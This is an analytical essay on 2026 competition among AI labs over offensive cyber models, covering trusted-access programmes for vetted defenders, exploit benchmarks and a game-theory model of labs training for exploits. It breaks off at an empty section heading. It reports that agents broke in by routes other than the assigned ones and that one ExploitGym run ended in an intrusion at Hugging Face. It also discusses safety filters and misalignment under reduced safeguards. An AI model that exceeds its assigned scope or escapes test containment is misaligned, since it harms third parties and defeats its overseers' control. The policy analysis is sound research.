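# Competition in offensive cyber capability among frontier AI developers, and the case for restricting access to vetted defenders

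## What the labs claim and the terms needed to judge it

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in software and use them to break into computer systems. For decades, fairly few people had this skill. Some worked for criminals or governments, and others for the firms that defend against them. In 2026 the leading AI developers began selling models that have a good deal of this capability, but they don't sell the strongest ones to everyone.

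By early November, three companies were giving vetted users special access to AI models for cybersecurity. OpenAI had just given a small group of approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in its Daybreak programme for security professionals. Anthropic's Glasswing programme served vetted users who needed abilities that its public models might block. Google was letting vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Flynn (2026) introduced Google's scheme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describing it as limited access for governments and trusted partners.

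Under these arrangements, generally called trusted access, approved users get a stronger or less restricted model than the public does. A vetted defender is a person or organisation that a developer has approved to use restricted cyber abilities for defence. Everyone else is subject to the developer's safeguards against misuse. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts, and using classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests or answers and block the dangerous ones.

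The companies justify limiting access to vetted defenders by saying that defenders must get these abilities before attackers do. They also compete over whose model is best at finding and exploiting flaws. This raises the questions of whether the competition pushes developers to train for attack, and whether limiting access is an adequate safeguard against misuse.

### One flaw, seen from both sides

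Programs keep much of their data in lists of numbered slots. If code asks for slot 5,000 in a list of ten, a well-made program blocks the request, because the memory at that position belongs to something else. This safeguard is called a bounds check. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw that could remove the check in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8's compiler makes code faster partly by dropping checks that look unnecessary. Because of an error in how it handled certain numbers, the compiler could treat a slot number as safe when it was far too large, and leave the check out. Code in a web page could then read or overwrite memory outside the list.

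The error is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to cause a security breach. Here it would be a web page that triggers the error and runs an attacker's instructions inside the browser. Many vulnerabilities can't be turned into exploits, because attackers can't reach them or because they only crash the program. An attacker who exploited this one would still have been confined to a sandbox, a sealed area meant to contain damage, and would generally have needed a second vulnerability to get out. The OpenAI model that found the first flaw also found a second. OpenAI's researchers reported their findings to Google, which issued a fix. Until Google received that report, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and for which no fix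 exists.

Vulnerability discovery is finding the error, which means reading and testing a great deal of code to see what its writers overlooked. Exploit development is turning that flaw into a page that reliably breaks the browser, by working past the defences around it. According to OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber, as Shao reported them, researchers used the model to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software underlying many servers. Of those, 588 were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known, so the model contributed only the exploits.

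Discovery and exploit development are both useful to attackers and defenders. A maintainer with several hundred bug reports has to decide which to fix first, and a working exploit shows whether a flaw is dangerous in practice. It can also show whether the fix holds. Discovery helps attackers because someone who knows of a flaw that nobody else has noticed is already partway to a break-in. OpenAI classes cybersecurity as dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, on the ground that the two sides' workflows often share underlying elements. Still, a finished exploit leaves its holder with less work to do before a breach than a bug report does. OpenAI's access tiers roughly reflect this difference. Most defenders start with a tier that covers discovery and code review, and exploit development requires further approval.

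Defenders differ from attackers in whether they have permission and what they do after finding a flaw. The OpenAI researchers told Google about theirs, while a criminal would have kept it secret. Neither difference is visible in a request to a model, so refusals strict enough to stop the criminal also stop the researcher. Developers get around this problem with trusted access, in which they vet the user and then judge that user's requests less strictly.

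### A race for scores and a "race to the top"

People who discuss this competition use the word "race" for two things that have little in common. One is a capability race, a competition to have the strongest model, which in this field means the highest scores on tests of cyber skill. When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 29 October, it said the model beat its rivals on vulnerability benchmarks, with 88.2% on a test called SEC-bench Pro (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, had scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of spotting vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. SC Media reported that result as a win over Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how such results are usually presented.

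Money is part of the explanation. The research firm Gartner forecast in September that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's $25.9 billion. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year. Shao links it to a push for business customers that included hiring a chief revenue officer from the security software industry.

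A "race to the top" is a competition in which developers push one another towards better safeguards. The phrase in this sense comes from Anthropic, which used it in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. That policy tied stronger safeguards to rising levels of model ability. Anthropic hoped that other laboratories would adopt similar policies and that commercial rivalry would then go into solving safety problems. It also lists starting such a race among its company values. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the interviewer Lex Fridman in November 2024 that the idea was to push other developers to do the right thing by setting an example. If a rival copies a safeguard, Anthropic loses any advantage the safeguard gave it, but the industry as a whole is better off.

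Critics, many of whom worry about AI risk as much as Anthropic does, say "race to the top" is a flattering name for taking part in the capability race. They argue that a lab must stay near the front for rivals to copy it, and that this means building stronger models, which everyone else must then catch up with. They can point to a fundraising document that the news site TechCrunch reported in April 2023, in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

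Some evidence supports Amodei's theory. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and such policies were rare before Anthropic's. But publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, and most of these measures remain voluntary. A better test of the theory is whether companies adopt safeguards that require them to give something up, such as the revenue from a model they withhold from most potential customers.

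Restricted cyber models seem to be that test, though an unclear one, because a restricted launch counts in both races. Google announced a winning score and limited access to vetted defenders in the same release, so the restriction is both a safeguard and a sign of how powerful the product must be. The same is true of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI describes one such threshold as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into businesses and industrial plants. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger safeguards, but it also has the abilities a professional security tester would like to buy.

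For this reason, a restricted release alone is weak evidence of which race a developer is running. What the developer trained the model to do is better evidence. OpenAI openly says that it trained its August model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to improve at tasks that include finding zero-days and developing exploit chains, and to refuse fewer dual-use requests. Whether this counts as training for attack depends on how much of the defensive justification one accepts.

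### The defensive justification in five premises

The developers make their case in product announcements and open letters, seldom as a connected argument. Put in order, it rests on five premises:

1. Attackers will soon have comparable models anyway.
2. Defenders gain more from early access than attackers cost them.
3. A developer can tell defenders from attackers.
4. Access stays with those approved, and they use it as approved.
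5. Defenders fix the flaws before the ability spreads.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to give the abilities to somebody. The release is restricted only if premises 3 and 4 hold; otherwise it is a delayed general release. Whether the delay improves security depends on premise 5.

All the urgency comes from premise 1. OpenAI predicts in its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months" as models around the world improve. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, made the slightly different point in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* that attackers do not need frontier models to cause real harm, and that mid-tier systems already help them. Outside evidence supports part of this. Bengio and colleagues note that, according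 to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. This establishes that attackers use AI, but not the more important claim that they have, or will soon have, anything comparable to the restricted models.

The justification also depends on what "soon" means. The defenders' head start is the time between when they get an ability and when attackers get a comparable one, and it must be neither very short nor very long. If attackers have already caught up, there is no head start. If they are many years behind, a developer that spreads the ability among hundreds of customers is creating a danger well before anyone else would have.

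The developers defend premise 2 with an argument about speed. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that the best way to reduce national risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises defenders a "critical head start", while conceding that the same capabilities could be an equally powerful threat in the wrong hands. If the tool is equally powerful for both sides, the defender's advantage has to come from something else, and there is a decent case that it does. Google can search Chrome's code before shipping it, and one fix protects every user who installs the update, whereas an attacker has to break into victims one at a time. But security professionals have long complained that a defender must close every hole while an attacker needs only one. The premise seems strong for a company like Google protecting its own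 browser, but it is much weaker for a water utility that runs twenty-year-old control software and has nobody on staff to read the reports.

Premise 3 concerns vetting. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access scales "with trust, validation, and safeguards". In practice, OpenAI relies on identity verification, legal attestations, monitoring and restrictions on approved uses, and it accepts individuals as well as organisations. These checks are good at establishing who someone is, but they show much less about what that person intends and nothing about what they will intend in the future.

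Premise 4 would remain in doubt even if vetting were perfect, because an honest customer can lose a password or employ someone dishonest. OpenAI required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September 2026, which addresses the password risk. The models pose a less familiar risk because they work as agents, taking long sequences of actions by themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that with reduced safeguards the danger may come "from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model does something its user never wanted. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. "Used as approved" therefore has to cover the model's actions as well as the customer's.

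The developers have least control over premise 5. "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization," OpenAI writes, and lists the steps that must follow: working out whether the weakness is exploitable, identifying the systems at risk, developing a fix and getting it into production. Most of that work falls to volunteer maintainers and overstretched administrators. The open letter recognizes that operators cannot patch some systems without disrupting essential services, and advises them to use other protections. Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, which increases the risk to everyone who has not yet installed it. A model that finds hundreds of new kernel flaws in one study makes premise 5 harder to satisfy, at least until fixing speeds up to match.

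### Differential access

The idea of arming defenders first is older than the programmes. In 2025 policy researchers developed it under the name differential access, which means shaping who gets AI cyber abilities so that defenders have the advantage. They argued that developers based access decisions on the harm an ability could do, without systematically asking which defenders could safely use it. They feared this would create an "offensive overhang", in which attackers adopt the new tools while defenders go without. Their framework offers developers three approaches, ranging from open to closed.

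| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the ability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities, such as those that free models already offer | Anyone, with encouragement and incentives for defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk abilities | Verified users, in tiers that depend on trust and need | Complex to run, and smaller organisations may lose out |
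| Deny by default | Abilities that would give minor groups the reach of a state, or make existing defences useless | A few selected defenders, under continuous monitoring | Most defenders go without |

Even the strictest approach normally includes some defenders. The framework also concedes from the start that no restriction can keep adversaries out for good, which restates premise 1. They can steal a restricted model, build their own, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's oversight.

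To choose an approach, a developer first measures the model's skill as a rough stand-in for risk. The suggested scale comes from the UK AI Security Institute and runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then sorts possible recipients by maturity, meaning that an organisation has good security of its own and can adopt the tools, and by criticality, meaning that a great deal depends on it.

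This sorting yields three types of defender. Keystone defenders, which score high on both qualities, are the makers of operating systems, the large cloud providers, the main security vendors and the government's own cyber agencies. Low-maturity critical actors, such as many energy and water operators, matter just as much but have old industrial equipment and few people who understand AI. The framework recommends reaching them largely through the security firms that already serve them. Force multipliers are independent researchers, bug hunters and academics who are skilled and quick to adopt new tools, though no large institution depends on any one of them. Because they are also numerous and hard to supervise, they would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities increased sharply.

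The labs' programmes mostly resemble the framework's "manage access" approach. OpenAI's is the clearest case, because it has tiers, checks identities and admits individual researchers. When presenting Daybreak, the company argued on principle that such abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Its security partners use the models in their customers' systems, as the framework prescribes for critical actors with low maturity. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has kept tighter control, which puts it closer to "deny by default". Google's programme falls somewhere between the two. It selects users for their criticality, and Google DeepMind gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples.

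It is harder to judge whether "manage access" is the right approach for models like these. The framework lists, among the abilities that call for "deny by default", finding and exploiting vulnerabilities so quickly that the ordinary process of reporting and fixing them becomes obsolete. OpenAI's own figures for the Linux kernel do not prove that GPT-6 Cyber can do this, but they make it a serious possibility. OpenAI began with a select group of customers and planned to extend access to everyone in its upper tier over the following weeks, whereas the framework suggests 90 days as a possible standard period for major software makers to search their own code with a new tool. OpenAI could answer that every week of delay leaves some legitimate defender exposed, which the framework counts as a real drawback.

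Two of the framework's warnings are relevant to the premises about vetting. The first is that organisations with access to the most dangerous abilities become valuable targets themselves, so each approval adds a place from which an attacker might steal access. The second is that a developer may be a poor judge of applicants, some of whom will be its competitors. The framework therefore raises the possibility of an independent body to run the checks, whereas OpenAI itself decides who gets the access it sells.

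## Competition for top scores on CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench

Developers usually report a score when they announce a new security model, and in 2026 most of these scores came from a few public tests. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can make a flawed program crash. ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether it can also take control of the program. A model can be excellent at crashing programs and still be unable to take control of one, so it matters which test developers are competing on.

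### From a crash to a working exploit

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 flaws that programmers had already found and fixed in 188 open-source projects. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and reports the ones that break them. For each flaw, the agent receives the program's source code from before the fix and a short description of what was wrong, and must write an input that triggers the flaw.

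A script marks each attempt by running the agent's input on the flawed version and the repaired one, both built with extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if the flawed version crashes and the repaired one doesn't, which is good evidence that it triggered the flaw in the description and not another. Reproducing a flaw takes skill, and Wang, Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to do it from a public report.

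But the description tells the agent roughly where to look, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can discover flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues rank agents on their public leaderboard using Level 1, which includes the description, rather than the harder Level 0, which omits it. The flaws are all memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++. False alarms don't lower an agent's score, and causing a crash is only the first step in developing an exploit.

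ExploitGym tasks start from that crash. The agent receives an input that already triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 such tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each target system holds a secret value that the agent can read only by breaking in. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the assigned flaw and not another one.

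Berkeley directed the project, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), and the paper has authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four academic institutions. The academics designed the test, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. The competing companies therefore helped develop the benchmark that now ranks them.

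In the main experiment, each agent had two hours per task. The models' safeguards and the target software's standard defences were off. The official score counts only exploits of the assigned flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120 and GPT-5.4 produced 54. No other model produced more than 15.

| Model | Broke in by any route | Exploited the assigned flaw | Still succeeded with standard defences on |
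|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 broke in 90 times by a route other than the assigned one. In such cases, the agent had typically noticed a more useful flaw nearby. The official score therefore understates what the agents could do in these conditions, but the standard defences stopped most of the exploits. The comparison between the two leading models isn't quite even, because Mythos Preview had an adjusted prompt and only one AI judge, Claude. In a check of 58 attempts, Claude made two mistakes, both in the agent's favour, an error rate too low to explain a gap of 37 exploits.

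ExploitGym doesn't cover Windows, iOS or Android, and some of the software flaws it includes are probably impossible to exploit. Wang, Schiller and colleagues estimate that 60 to 70% are exploitable, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so a perfect agent would score around 65%. They also caution that a higher score reflects stronger exploitation abilities or risks, "but not necessarily better or safer models overall".

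*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only 41 flaws, all in V8, and leaves V8's own defences on, as they are in the browser people use. It scores agents on a ladder of 16 steps instead of pass or fail. On the lowest steps the agent reaches the faulty code and makes it crash. Higher up it reads and writes memory inside V8's sandbox, then outside it, and at the top it runs code of its own choosing. Software does all the grading and sets random challenges for the harder steps, so an agent can't pass by claiming success. The agent also gets the published fix, which puts it in the position of an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before users have installed the update.

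Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so under the same conditions. All eight could trigger some of the flaws, but almost all failed to escape the sandbox. The benchmark tests only one component of one browser, and Lee and Brumley credited each model with its best results from three attempts, but the difference between 18 and none is unlikely to be due to luck.

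### The 2026 lead on CyberGym

When CyberGym launched in June 2025, the best agents solved about 20% of its tasks. A later version of the CyberGym paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues gives 22.0% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic reported 83.1% for Mythos Preview. That figure covers all 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which collects published scores and cautions that they aren't directly comparable. Five weeks later Microsoft took the lead with MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents (Microsoft, *Defense at AI speed*, 2026). By late August the security vendor TrendAI had claimed first place, nearly four points above the previous leader (Gibson, *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*, 2026).

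| Date in 2026 | Entry | What it is | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Model | 83.1% |
| 12 May | MDASH (Microsoft) | Harness with several public models | 88.45% |
| 17 June | MDASH, rebuilt | Harness with the same models | 96.5%, counting any crash |
| By late July | GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | Model | 85.6% |
| By late July | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Model | 83.8% |
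| 27 July | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | Harness with a new Microsoft model | 95.95%, counting any crash |
| August | AESIR (TrendAI) | Harness with seven models | 97.0% |

A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Every agent needs one, but MDASH and AESIR are elaborate harnesses that pass work between several models, while the Anthropic and OpenAI entries were single models. GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* mentioned this distinction, but it was easy to miss in a ranked list.

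The scores above 95% also don't all measure the same thing. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gave the July result as 96%. According to a clarification dated 13 August, that figure includes crashes from flaws other than the one in the description. The score is 90.4% if at least one of the agent's inputs has to trigger the right flaw. CyberGym introduced a rule in July that requires the agent to choose a single final input, and Microsoft's leaderboard score under that rule was 86.3%.

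Before the clarification appeared, The Next Web (2026) had reported the larger number as 12 points above Mythos. The 86.3% score reduces the lead over Mythos 5 to 2.5 points, assuming that Anthropic's figure follows a similar rule. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has reported that frontier models cause some kind of crash at least 95% of the time, so there may be no meaningful lead on the looser count.

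A difference of a few points means little this close to the maximum score. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that further problems lower the practical maximum below 95%. It therefore calls CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models. The security company depthfirst reached the same conclusion from its own runs in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Some of the failures it saw came from mismatches between the description, the fix and the expected crash, and it argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work. depthfirst has its own test to promote, but its account of the failures is consistent with Epoch AI's.

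According to TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, AESIR reached 97% after 60 rounds of development. It draws on an archive of more than 15,500 inputs that had worked in the past, covering more than 180 software projects, and it solved about 30% of the tasks without using a language model. Microsoft, by contrast, withheld OSS-Fuzz's existing inputs from MDASH during its CyberGym run because some might have contained the answers. Using past experience makes sense in a product for defenders, but it means the 97% partly reflects TrendAI's accumulated knowledge of these particular projects.

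Models score much lower on unfamiliar targets. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), agents attack 100 private web systems without seeing the source code. As of 25 November, the best model had solved 22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 12, though it scored 84.5% on CyberGym in TrendAI's table. The two results aren't directly comparable, because CyberGym tests memory errors rather than web flaws, and refusals may explain part of the gap. Still, a buyer would be badly mistaken to read 84.5% as the share of real flaws the model could handle.

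### Separating the harness from the model

Microsoft argues that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". Its best evidence is that MDASH's score rose from 88.45% to 96.5% in June, when its engineers rebuilt the software but kept the models they had used in May. Some of that rise may come from counting any crash as a success. The engineers then tried newer models on the 52 tasks MDASH still failed. The best combination solved 23, which would have raised the score to 98.1%, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026).

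This experiment also undercuts Microsoft's later claim, in its *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), that using the new model for most of the work improved MDASH from 88.4% to 95.95%. MDASH had already reached 96.5% in June without that model. The new model's contribution seems to have been a lower price, which Microsoft puts at 50% below that of its previous best configuration. That saving may matter more than another point on CyberGym to defenders with a lot of code to scan.

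TrendAI goes further than Microsoft and concludes that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. CyberGym's history makes this hard to believe. The model was the biggest change between GPT-5's 22.0% and Mythos Preview's 83.1%. By the time harness builders took the top places on the leaderboard, the available models could already do most of the tasks, so a better model could raise the score only a little.

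ExploitBench offers a cleaner comparison, because Lee and Brumley varied the harness while keeping the model the same. GPT-5.5 never reached the top of the ladder in their plain harness, but reached it on one flaw when run in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview reached it on 18 flaws in the plain harness. Lee and Brumley also prompted the agents to continue when they got stuck or gave up. This raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained a foothold inside V8 from 13 to 22, but halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. In November, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) used the same 41 tasks to study how results change when an agent has to continue after it would have stopped.

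A harness can therefore change an exploit score substantially, so developers should describe the harness when they report a score. But for the hardest part of exploit development, escaping the sandbox and running code, the model made far more difference than any harness Lee and Brumley used. Competition on those tests pushes developers to improve the model itself, so it bears more directly on the question of training for attack.

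### Scores in product launches

Few people who read these launch announcements could try the products. In May, only Microsoft's security engineers and a small group of customers in a private preview could use MDASH. The public learned its CyberGym score and that researchers had used it to find 16 new flaws in Windows. When access is this limited, outsiders have little else to judge a product by, so a place at the top of a leaderboard is valuable to the seller.

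At the July launch, Suleyman and Gallot described MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH as "beating Mythos, Gemini and GPT" on what they called the gold standard benchmark. Only MDASH customers whom Microsoft has reviewed and approved may use the model, and they can run it only inside MDASH. In Microsoft's chart, the four rivals scored between 83.2% and 85.6%. CircleID reports that one of them, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, was running inside CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing code. Its score therefore also depended partly on a harness. The model's successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, later beat GPT-5.5-Cyber by less than a point. Google gives vetted users access to its restricted cyber tools through the Fairwind Program.

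MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is also evidence that this competition does not always lead to training for attack. Microsoft used the model to get its headline CyberGym result, but says it trained the model for defensive tasks such as patching and not for offensive ones such as deploying malware. Tested alone on ExploitGym, the model produced no working exploits and scored zero in all three categories. Some of those zeros may be refusals, because Microsoft tested the release version and had set its safeguards to be cautious.

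That would not have worked on the newer tests. CyberGym is almost no longer useful for ranking models, and its obvious replacements, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, reward taking control of the target. In November, the headline figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber was its ExploitGym score, as in Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). Competing on these newer tests gives a lab a much stronger reason to train for exploit development than competing on CyberGym, where the task is to make old programs crash.

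### How much of the testing measures defence

Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks in June 2026 to build a combined index of cyber ability, and found only one that explicitly focused on defence. That benchmark, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, tests whether a model can read reports about attackers' behaviour and write rules to detect it in a company's activity logs. Most of the others measure how well a model builds exploits.

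The imbalance is probably less extreme than one in fifteen. Epoch AI was checking Anthropic's claims about finding and exploiting flaws, so it had reason to look for offensive tests, and TrendAI counts around 175 cybersecurity benchmarks for AI. Some of the fifteen tests are also not purely offensive. CyberGym, for example, involves reproducing reported flaws, which maintainers have to do before they can fix them.

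Benchmarks can also measure defence. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scored agents separately on detecting, exploiting and patching 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex patched 90% and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a broader successor to CyberGym from the same Berkeley group, tests agents on discovery, proof and repair across 920 flaws in 139 projects. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which also tests finding and fixing flaws, had a top score of 80.36% on 5 November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at about 78%.

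Developers could have used existing tests to compete on repair, but the launches described here led with scores for finding or exploiting flaws. Microsoft's model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash includes defensive results, among them 0.553 for threat intelligence and 0.33 for malware analysis. Microsoft left these results out of the announcement, perhaps because they are not very impressive.

Repair is harder to score than attack because it takes careful testing to show that a fix closes the hole without breaking anything else in the program. No model benchmark could cover much of the rest of defence, such as getting a fix installed. These limits make some imbalance in the tests understandable, but they also mean that a record score, even on a defensive test, is weak evidence that defenders will fix flaws before attackers can use them.

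### A game between two labs

A simple game theory model shows how labs could end up training for exploits even if they would all prefer that none did. Suppose two labs each decide whether to train their next model for exploit development. The payoffs are illustrative and stand for everything a lab cares about, including sales and reputation. In each cell, Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B trains for exploits |
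|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A trains for exploits** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 4 by training and 3 by holding back. If Lab B trains, Lab A gets 2 by training and 1 by holding back. Training is better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, and the same reasoning applies to Lab B. Both therefore train and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without either lab being reckless.

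Now suppose that buyers or regulators impose a penalty of 2 on any lab that trains for exploits.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B trains for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Lab A trains for exploits** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by training. If Lab B trains, Lab A gets 1 by holding back and 0 by training. Holding back is now the better choice in both cases, so both labs do it and get 3 each, and neither incurs the penalty.

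With these payoffs, training never gains a lab more than 1 point, so any penalty above 1 is enough if it is certain. Making the penalty likely is harder. A penalty of 2 has an expected value above 1 only when the chance of being caught is above one half, and a regulator can't easily see what a lab trained its model to do, particularly because exploit skill may also come from general improvement in coding.

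The penalty also has to apply to every lab. If it falls only on Lab A, Lab A holds back and gets a payoff of 1, while Lab B trains and gets 4. A rule that binds only one country's labs could have this result, and so could a boycott by customers who buy from only one lab.

Labs might also restrain each other without any penalty, because they compete again with every new model. A lab that breaks an informal truce gains 1 point in that round, but it loses 1 point in every later round if its rival responds by training for exploits from then on. Breaking the truce therefore leaves a lab worse off if it cares enough about future rounds. But this works only if each lab can tell whether the other has kept the truce, and published exploit scores are poor evidence of that because they measure what a model can do, not how it gained the ability.

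Buyers seem unlikely to impose the penalty, since a high exploit score makes a model more attractive to professional security testers. The penalty would have to come from regulators or an agreement between the labs.

The developers could fairly object that the payoffs leave out the public. If their defensive argument is right, the world might be less secure if both labs held back. The game can't settle whether the argument is right, but it does show that the labs would make the same choice either way, so their choice is no evidence for it.

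### Whether safeguards depend on these tests

The best defense of the tests is that safeguards can't be set without them, because developers need to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The industry's own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), covers thresholds, capability assessments, measures against misuse, and assessments of whether those measures work.

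ExploitGym has already been useful for testing safeguards. Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 again with OpenAI's default safety filters on, and it produced no exploits. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. These runs used ordinary prompts, so they don't show how well the filters would work against someone determined to bypass them. They do show that the filters had an effect, which a developer could establish only with a test that the unfiltered model can pass.

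Safety work also needs tests that are hard enough. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at first looked similar partly because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated. ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the gap between them. A developer relying on the older tests could have given both models the same safeguards. Governments have this problem too. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models were already exceeding what existing tests could measure as a US deadline of 1 August for new testing standards approached. The UK AI Security Institute built a harder cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must attack from start to finish. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat it in the first round.

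The reply is a convincing argument for testing but a much weaker one for putting the results in a product launch, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know what its model can do, not whether it came first. A lab could give its full results to independent evaluators and tell the public which threshold the model had reached. Outsiders would then find the results harder to check. They could see the difference between Microsoft's 96% and its 86.3% only because CyberGym is public and has published scoring rules.

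Publishing two scores for each model would keep most of that openness and change what the labs compete for. One score would show what the model can do with safeguards off, as a vetted defender might use it, and the other what an ordinary customer can get it to do. GPT-5.5's scores on ExploitGym are 120 and 0. If labs gave both scores equal prominence at launch, they would have a reason to keep the ordinary customer's score low, which is much closer to what Anthropic meant by a race to the top.

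Developers could also use the tests as training material, which reporting two scores would not prevent. To train a model by trial and error, a developer needs realistic targets and automatic marking, and these tests supply both. Lee and Brumley have released the ExploitBench code and its test environments for anyone to use. BB Arena keeps its test systems private so that models can't have trained on them, but it also advertises "Black-box labs for AI training". Microsoft used realistic security environments of this general kind to develop MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for defensive work. A lab that wanted a higher ExploitGym score could train a model to write exploits in the same way, and its rising score would then measure a danger that the competition had helped to create. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping their hardest tasks private, but they still have to contain the agents during testing.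 One ExploitGym test in 2026 ended in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

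## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview led both of the harder exploit tests. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, the company said it had no plans to make it generally available and would give access only to members of Project Glasswing, a new defensive programme. Critics soon called the restriction marketing, and the debate that followed produced a good deal of evidence on premise 2, the claim that defenders' gains from early access outweigh the harm attackers do to them.

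### What Anthropic offered, and to whom

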